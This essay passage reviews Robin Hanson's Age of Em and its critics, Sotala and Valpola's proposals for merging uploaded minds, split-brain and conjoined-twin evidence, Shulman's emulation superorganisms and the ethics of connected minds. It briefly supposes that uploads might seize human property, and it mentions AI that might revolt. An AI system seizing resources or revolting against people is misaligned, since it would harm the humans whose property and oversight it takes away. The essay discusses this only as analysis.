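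Hanson expects a typical working upload to run 1,000 times faster than a person, far faster than today's chips could run a detailed emulation. Humans would earn no wages and live on their investments. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but one or two thousand years for a typical upload.

### How fast the economy could grow

Hanson assumes in his book that the economy doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times larger after a year. Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim" in his main critique, published on Econlib, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present growth rate.

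To argue that an economy of copied minds could grow quickly, Hanson cites a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also notes that growth accelerated enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Caplan replies that zoning, natural resources and many other bottlenecks would hold growth back. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that earlier eras had obstacles too, and that a city or nation that removed them could quickly dominate the world.

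Two past accelerations show that large jumps in growth are possible, but they are weak evidence for the size of the next one. Energy would also soon become a problem. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, it would match that sunlight in about 13 months. Growth would then have to slow, use much less energy per dollar of output, or move into space.

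In *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that uploads could automate mining and manufacturing in space, use the output to build more factories, and soon surround the sun with solar collectors. He doubts that society would stay fairly recognisable during the transition, as Hanson's forecasts assume. Commenters reply that resources would still be scarce and that supply and demand would still work. They are probably right, but that isn't enough to support Hanson's detailed predictions about cities, firms and families. Armstrong himself mentions a better defence, which is that unforeseen friction usually makes big changes slower than people expect, but this also counts against Hanson's forecast that the economy would double monthly.

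### Whether employers would enslave uploads

Caplan's other major objection is that most uploads would be slaves. He argues that humans will feel little sympathy for software, so the law won't protect it. In his view, employers will choose docile people to copy. They can then test a few dozen copies under threat of death, learn exactly how much that person can do, and punish any copy that does less. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, so he regards this as a good outcome for humanity.

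Hanson replies that slaves have rarely been very productive, and that pain motivates people mainly in routine physical work. He also notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment, unless someone killed them against their will. At Hanson's request, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80% wrong. Using the same list of complaints, Hanson put the figure at 63%.

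History may be a poor guide here, because no slave owner could test identical copies of a worker. In his book, Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in slavery. In the lawyer example, an owner would save $3,000, the fifth of the wage that makes a copy's life worth living. At the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times the cost of hardware, an owner could save three quarters of the wage. His point about willing volunteers is stronger, but it applies only to the first uploads, and only while they control their own copies.

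Caplan also worries about what uploads might do to humans. He supposes that each generation of uploads has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. About 100 generations in one calendar year would give

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx39\%.$$

If emulations ran at Hanson's typical speed and a generation lasted 30 years, only about 33 generations would pass and the risk would be about 15% a year. That is still alarming for anyone who plans to live on investments. Hanson says he offered a peaceful retirement only as "a reasonable hope".

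### Whether the lives would be worth living

Alexander accepts much of Hanson's economics but expects competition to remove more of human nature than Hanson does. Employers could adjust an upload's brain to act as if it were always on a stimulant, without the bodily side effects. They might also control its reward system so that it only wanted to think about its work. Alexander sees little difference between such a society and an economy of machines trading with one another for nobody's benefit.

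In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work, so employers would have reason to keep all three. He adds that people already admire many workaholics, including Alexander. This is a good answer to the fear of permanent stimulants, but it is less convincing about reward control, because an employer could let an upload keep its breaks and friendships and still decide what the upload wants.

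Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argue about whether governments should prevent mass copying. James Hughes, a bioethicist, would limit copying and working hours, and reserve 30% of each upload's computing time for its own interests. Hanson replies that these limits would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. An upload who needs 10,000 workers can hire them for $1 million or secretly copy himself for $10,000, and his copies are unlikely to report him. Stopping him might mean inspecting every powerful computer in the world. Hughes agrees this would need global governance but thinks better surveillance technology could make it affordable.

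Hughes also thinks that people who don't yet exist have no rights, so limiting copies wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks that creating a life worth living is good, and that a serious drawback of raising wages is that it would prevent vast numbers of such lives. He isn't troubled by what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one.

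Even Hanson's view requires that the uploads' lives be worth living, which would be hard to check. He asks readers to consider how the era looks to its residents. But selection would favour uploads who value life under almost any conditions, so their approval would be weak evidence that the conditions were good.

### If human-level AI comes first

Hanson accepted in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive cost. If that AI comes first, the era may never begin. Employers won't pay more for an upload than for an AI that does the same work, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost of running an upload at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if the upload runs at five times human speed, each hour it experiences costs $4,000 to $16,000. The price would have to fall 200- to 800-fold to match a person paid $20 an hour,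 and further to match a cheaper AI. Until then, no lender would finance copies for ordinary jobs, and competition for low-paid work could not select for particular values among uploads.

The wage argument still holds if AI arrives first, because it applies to any worker that exists as software. An AI with no minimum standard of living would push wages lower still. In the lawyer example, copying would continue until the wage fell past $15,000 to $12,000, the cost of the hardware and the loan. Hanson notes in the essay that his financial advice also suits a world where AI arrives first. He applies his argument for integration to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

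People might still copy themselves for company or as insurance against death. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that mass-produced minds could have stronger claims to resources and influence than humans do. A government would have to decide how many votes to give someone who had made a thousand copies of themselves.

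## Joining uploaded minds in Sotala and Valpola's scenarios

In Hanson's economy of copies, each copy is a separate person who has to learn from the others by talking or reading. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider what might happen if people could connect their brains instead. They define mind coalescence as the partial or complete merging of minds through artificial connections between brains, which could link uploads or living people.

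| Degree of joining | What people share | Minds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better communication | Sounds, images, tastes and abstract ideas, sent straight from brain to brain | Two |
| Copied memories | One person's knowledge, added to another person's brain | Two |
| Partial merging | A common store of memories, used by several streams of thought | Open to dispute |
| Full merging | Memories and attention | One |

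Sotala and Valpola want to show only that coalescence is possible in principle, and they say they leave out many details.

### Why people might join

Sotala and Valpola's main example is an economist who joins minds with a physicist. Some idea in physics might solve a problem in economics, but neither person can see the connection alone, and the economist doesn't know which questions to ask. A joined mind would have both kinds of knowledge.

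Joining could also help people cooperate. Members of a large group are tempted to let others do the work, and each has to trust that the rest are committed to the goal. Two minds that merge have the same goals afterwards, so neither can cheat the other. Sotala and Valpola also mention other reasons for joining, including love, curiosity about how someone else thinks, and the wish to think about several things at once, which someone might do by joining with a copy of themselves.

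Sotala predicted in an earlier sketch, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009), that joined uploads would outcompete separate ones. He compared a society to an airliner's crew, who start adjusting the altitude while the captain is still talking to flight control. Faster links between people should make such a group work better. But the example also shows a benefit of separate minds, because a co-pilot who heard the message independently can correct a captain who misheard it, while a fully merged crew might all make the same mistake.

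### What split-brain patients show

Sotala and Valpola describe full merging as a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons occasionally treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech. After the surgery, a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right will say they saw "dog" and draw a fire with their left hand, but never report seeing "hot dog".

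Sotala and Valpola take such results to mean that the operation creates two conscious minds. If so, connecting two people's brains in a similar way should turn two minds into one.

Neuroscientists are less sure about the first step. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers with differing views, concluded that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether split-brain patients have one mind or two. Patients usually can't compare shapes across the two halves of the visual field, but they can report where a flash appeared anywhere in it, with either hand or in words. They behave normally around other people and say they feel unchanged. The hemispheres might be exchanging information through deeper brain structures, or cueing each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face.

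Newer tests support the classic picture of disconnection. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. When an experimenter touched one of their fingers, they could indicate the spot on the same hand in 36 of 38 trials, but the matching spot on the other hand in only 7 of 41, no better than guessing. One woman insisted that she felt nothing when holding an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand perfectly.

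A fourth patient, BT, still had about one centimetre of his corpus callosum. He scored 10 out of 10 in both versions of the touch test and showed no disconnection in vision, touch or language. Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also showed widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with a small remnant.

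This is encouraging for coalescence because it suggests that joining two brains might take far fewer connections than a whole corpus callosum contains. But two strangers' brains would have to learn to communicate from scratch, whereas BT's hemispheres had worked together since birth and his remaining fibres were already in the right places. His brain had also had time to adapt, since Bekir and colleagues tested him about six years after surgery.

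Reversing the operation may also take more than replacing the fibres that surgeons cut. A split-brain patient's hemispheres still share a brainstem, a body and a past. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes networks that remain active on both sides after a complete cut, probably because of links below the cortex. If those links keep a patient's mind unified, connecting two people's cortices would not reproduce them.

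Theories of consciousness also differ on what joining would do. According to integrated information theory, a conscious mind exists wherever a measure of integration called phi reaches a peak. A weak link between two brains would leave a peak in each, but if the link became strong enough, phi would be highest for the pair, and one mind would replace two. Recurrent processing theory doesn't require information to be integrated for a mind to be unified, so it allows for a split-brain patient with a single mind. BT's results can't settle which theory is right, because they show that information crosses between his hemispheres but not how many minds experience it.

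### The exocortex, step by step

Directly connected brains would probably have only one focus of attention between them. Sotala and Valpola think that if someone later cut the connection, each person might get their own mind back but lose access to everything the other knew. They therefore prefer connecting people through an exocortex, an artificial extension that integrates with the brain the way the brain's own parts integrate with each other.

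1. Surgeons implant electrodes that connect a person's cortex to a device the person carries.
2. The cortex and the device learn what each other's signals mean. This would take at least days, and more likely months or years.
3. The exocortex begins to share the brain's work, including the storage of memories. The person would probably not notice where a given thought took place.
4. As the original cortex ages and loses cells, the exocortex gradually takes over its functions.
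5. When the biological brain dies, the person continues in the exocortex and can be copied like any other software.

A person whose cortex alone had been replaced would be only a partial upload, because the rest of the brain would still need replacing.

Two people could also connect their exocortices long before the last step. Sotala and Valpola imagine a standard interface that each person learns once, like a language, and can then use with strangers. Later, a mature exocortex might run several streams of thought at the same time. Each would have its own short-term activity, but all would use the same synapses. If $w_0$ is a synapse's original strength and two streams change it by $\Delta w_A$ and $\Delta w_B$, the simplest way to combine what they learned is

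$$w=w_0+\Delta w_A+\Delta w_B.$$

This might work when the streams learn unrelated things. But if one stream strengthens a synapse by 0.3 and the other weakens it by 0.3, the changes cancel out and both may forget something. Sotala and Valpola say it is an open question what one mind would need to have several conscious streams.

The other route is to scan the brains first, which destroys them, and connect the emulations afterwards. Joining would then be a software problem. A programmer could link a neuron in Albert's emulation to one in Bob's as easily as to another of Albert's own. The hard part would be knowing which neurons to link, since no two people's brains have the same wiring. Emulations would make trial and error much easier, because a team could test a merger on copies and delete the failures, if the uploads agreed to this.

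Copies of one upload would be the easiest minds to join. They start with identical wiring, so every neuron in one copy has a counterpart in the others. Sotala noted in 2009 that a method that worked for two copies would quickly extend to all the copies, and that copies have good reason to trust one another.

### Three assumptions about the cortex

The exocortex plan depends on three claims about how the cortex works, and they have not held up equally well.

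If every area of cortex processes information in much the same way, engineers could build an exocortex by copying one procedure rather than hundreds. As evidence for this similarity, Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on young animals in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, which then developed visual representations. Mice born with a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment learned to see additional colours. Adults can learn to "see" through a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue.

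This is good evidence that cortex is flexible, especially early in life. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, since two areas could both learn to process images while using different rules. Even if there is only one, engineers would have to know what it is for this part of the plan to work, and neuroscientists have not yet agreed on the rules for long-term plasticity.

**Attention through competition.** Sotala and Valpola rely on a model called biased competition. Each area of cortex chooses between possible interpretations of its input, and other areas influence the choice. The support for interpretation $i$ is roughly

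$$S_i=e_i+\sum_k c_k\,a_{k,i},$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence from the area's own input, $a_{k,i}$ is how strongly area $k$ favours that interpretation, and $c_k$ is the strength of the connection from area $k$. Suppose a blurry animal gives "cat" a score of 5.5 and "dog" a score of 5. If an area that has just registered barking adds 1 to "dog", then "dog" wins. Because the areas keep influencing one another, they tend to settle on the same object, and the person pays attention to it. An exocortex that joined this competition could become part of the same attention.

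Later evidence fits the idea that long-range connections influence choices without dictating them. *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections* cites a proposal that fibres in the corpus callosum drive their targets only in combination with other inputs. Sotala and Valpola also claim that cutting the connections across the cortex leaves two independent minds, but attention doesn't divide completely. De Haan and colleagues report that split-brain patients can search each half of a display separately, while some other attention tasks still involve both hemispheres. An exocortex might therefore have to connect to deeper structures as well.

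The brain already seems to move memories between areas. New long-term memories depend at first on the hippocampus and gradually become established in the cortex. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half can remember what happened while it slept only after both halves have been awake together. Sotala and Valpola infer that memories could also move into an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain.

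BT's recovery gives limited support to this claim. Some earlier patients with similar remnants still had problems when researchers tested them within six months of surgery, so BT's brain may have slowly found new routes for information, which would fit the prediction that integration takes months or years. But rerouting new information is different from moving a lifetime of old memories. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that an adult who loses the area for colour vision may never see colour again, which suggests that the cortex doesn't routinely keep spare copies of its skills elsewhere. An exocortex would have to learn each skill before the original tissue failed, and nobody has shown that one can.

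### The bandwidth gap

Sotala and Valpola estimated that joining minds would take at least millions of connections. The best human implant they cited for controlling devices by thought had 96 electrodes.

| Link | Approximate number of channels |
|---|---|
| Cochlear implant for hearing | 16 to 22 electrodes |
| Experimental implant of 2006 | 96 electrodes |
| Neuralink's first human implant, 2024 | 1,024 electrodes |
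| Sotala and Valpola's minimum | Millions of connections |
| Corpus callosum | 200 million fibres |

The corpus callosum has about 195,000 times as many fibres as the Neuralink implant has electrodes. If BT's remnant held a tenth of the usual number, which is only a guess, it would still have about 20,000 fibres for each electrode in the implant. An electrode is also a poor substitute for a fibre, because it picks up whichever neurons are nearby, while a fibre connects one neuron to particular targets.

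Between these two implants, from 2006 to 2024, the number of electrodes doubled about every 5.3 years. At that rate, implants would reach a million electrodes in about 2076 and 200 million in about 2117. Two devices are too few for a reliable forecast, and progress could speed up. Still, these dates fall in the same range as the forecasts for human emulation, so they don't support Sotala and Valpola's guess that a physical exocortex would arrive before full uploading.

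Sotala and Valpola were right that useful products can pay for progress along the way. A cochlear implant with 22 electrodes helps people understand speech, whereas a partly finished upload is of little use to anyone.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, may already share some experiences. Scans show a thin line of tissue between their brains, which their neurosurgeon calls a thalamic bridge, after the thalamus, the brain's relay centre. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes Krista taking a drink while Tatiana looked elsewhere. Tatiana's eyes widened, she put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!"

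The family of Krista and her conjoined twin says that each can see through the other's eyes and that they used to exchange thoughts silently. After Krista had a serious seizure, their mother told Maclean's, in *Conjoined twins share each other's senses*, that the twins still shared vision but their silent exchanges had become less consistent.

Most of this evidence comes from relatives and journalists. Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) warned that children's special abilities often disappear in formal tests. The blog post *HemiHive, in Hiding* complained that, eleven years after the twins' birth, researchers had still not published their data on the shared vision.

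Better tests could show that information passes between the twins, but not whether they share one experience or have two similar ones. The philosopher Tom Cochrane (2021) accepts this limit in *A case of shared consciousness*, but argues that the twins most likely do share experiences, because the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If the activity behind a taste occurs in one place and both twins have access to it, there may be only one experience of that taste.

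The twins remain two people with different preferences, so their case suggests that a modest link can pass on sensations without merging two minds. It is weaker evidence about linking adults, because the twins' brains developed together from before birth.

### Obstacles and personal identity

Even if the technology worked, people might not want to use it. Joining minds could expose all of a person's secrets, including those friends had told them in confidence. Two people might think they agree and find out after merging that they don't. In Sotala and Valpola's example, two communists join minds to promote communism, then realise that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also create a mind with hidden flaws to join a group and sabotage it.

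Suppose Albert and Bob merge completely into a person called Albob, who remembers both lives. On some theories of personal identity, psychological continuity is enough for survival, so Albob is both Albert and Bob. On others, a person cannot survive as someone whom another person also has a claim to be, so Albob is a new person and Albert and Bob no longer exist. The answer would affect whether merging people against their will counts as murder. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether Albob must honour a contract that only Bob signed, and what happens to Albob's own contracts if the two later separate.

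Sotala and Valpola expect that if joined uploads earn more than separate ones, the kind of selection Hanson describes will weaken people's attachment to a separate identity. They compare the result to bacteria, which swap useful genes without preserving a fixed genetic identity. Joined minds might trade memories in the same way, until the only lasting differences between them were their basic goals.

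That outcome depends on whether people can copy knowledge without also copying values, which Sotala and Valpola leave open. The two may be hard to separate. A doctor's memories of treating patients, for example, contain medical knowledge but may also be part of why the doctor cares about patients. If copying memories also copies values, heavy trading would blur people's goals as well.

### Shulman's superorganisms

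A group of uploads could act almost like one mind without any connection between their brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who each have their own thoughts and experiences but will accept deletion when it helps the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Because each copy would run only briefly, it would have little time to develop goals of its own.

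Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make them willing members. Some might see deletion as only a loss of memories, as Hanson expects many uploads to, and others might value a cause above their own survival, as some soldiers do. In a survey Shulman cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. But he acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about dying while a copy is already alive somewhere else, which is harder to agree to than the ​idea that a later copy is you.

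He sees both danger and promise in these groups. Ordinary people would be horrified by the idea of a surprise attack that would destroy a rival country if retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. A superorganism could replace its losses, so it might attack anyway. Its members' loyalty could also make treaties easier to enforce. Rival groups could send joint inspection teams anywhere, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take military secrets home.

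In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property rights and contracts could achieve most of these gains. An upload could agree before being copied that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He also argues that a group would lose much of what its members learn if it kept returning to one saved mind. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, and there may be no easy way to combine their skills in one mind.

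If coalescence worked, copies could specialise and then merge what they had learned, which would make superorganisms more competitive than Hanson expects. Without it, his objection is strong for jobs that require long experience and weaker for short, routine tasks.

### Counting joined minds and their welfare

Philosophers have begun to ask what people would owe to minds that overlap. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Sebo distinguishes two kinds of connection. "Networked" minds are directly linked, so one can, for example, place an experience in the other's memory. "Combined" minds share some of the same mental states, so two of them could both feel a single pain, rather than similar pains as two networked minds could.

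If two people feel one pain, it could count once, because there is one pain, or twice, because two people suffer. Sebo leans towards counting it once and adding any further effects it has on each person. This seems right for Albob, who was created by merging two people, since the merger surely doesn't make his one headache twice as bad. But counting once seems wrong for two friends who share only the feeling in one hand, because a burn to that hand would spoil the day for both of them.

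Roelofs and Sebo reconcile these reactions by arguing that how good or bad an experience is depends on how it fits into the rest of a person's mental life. The friends' mental lives are mostly separate, so one burn can do two different kinds of harm, whereas Albob has only one mental life for a headache to disrupt. The Hogan twins may be a real example. Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and once tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Even if they share a single taste, it is part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana.

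How a merged mind is counted could determine whether the merger makes the world better or worse. Suppose Albert and Bob each have 10 units of happiness and merge into Albob, who has 15. If Albob counts as one person, total happiness falls from 20 to 15, although he is happier than either man was. If he counts as two, it rises to 30.

Sebo also argues that connected minds still have duties to each other as long as they have separate points of view. However closely two people are linked, neither should simply overrule the other, and they should look for a compromise when they disagree.
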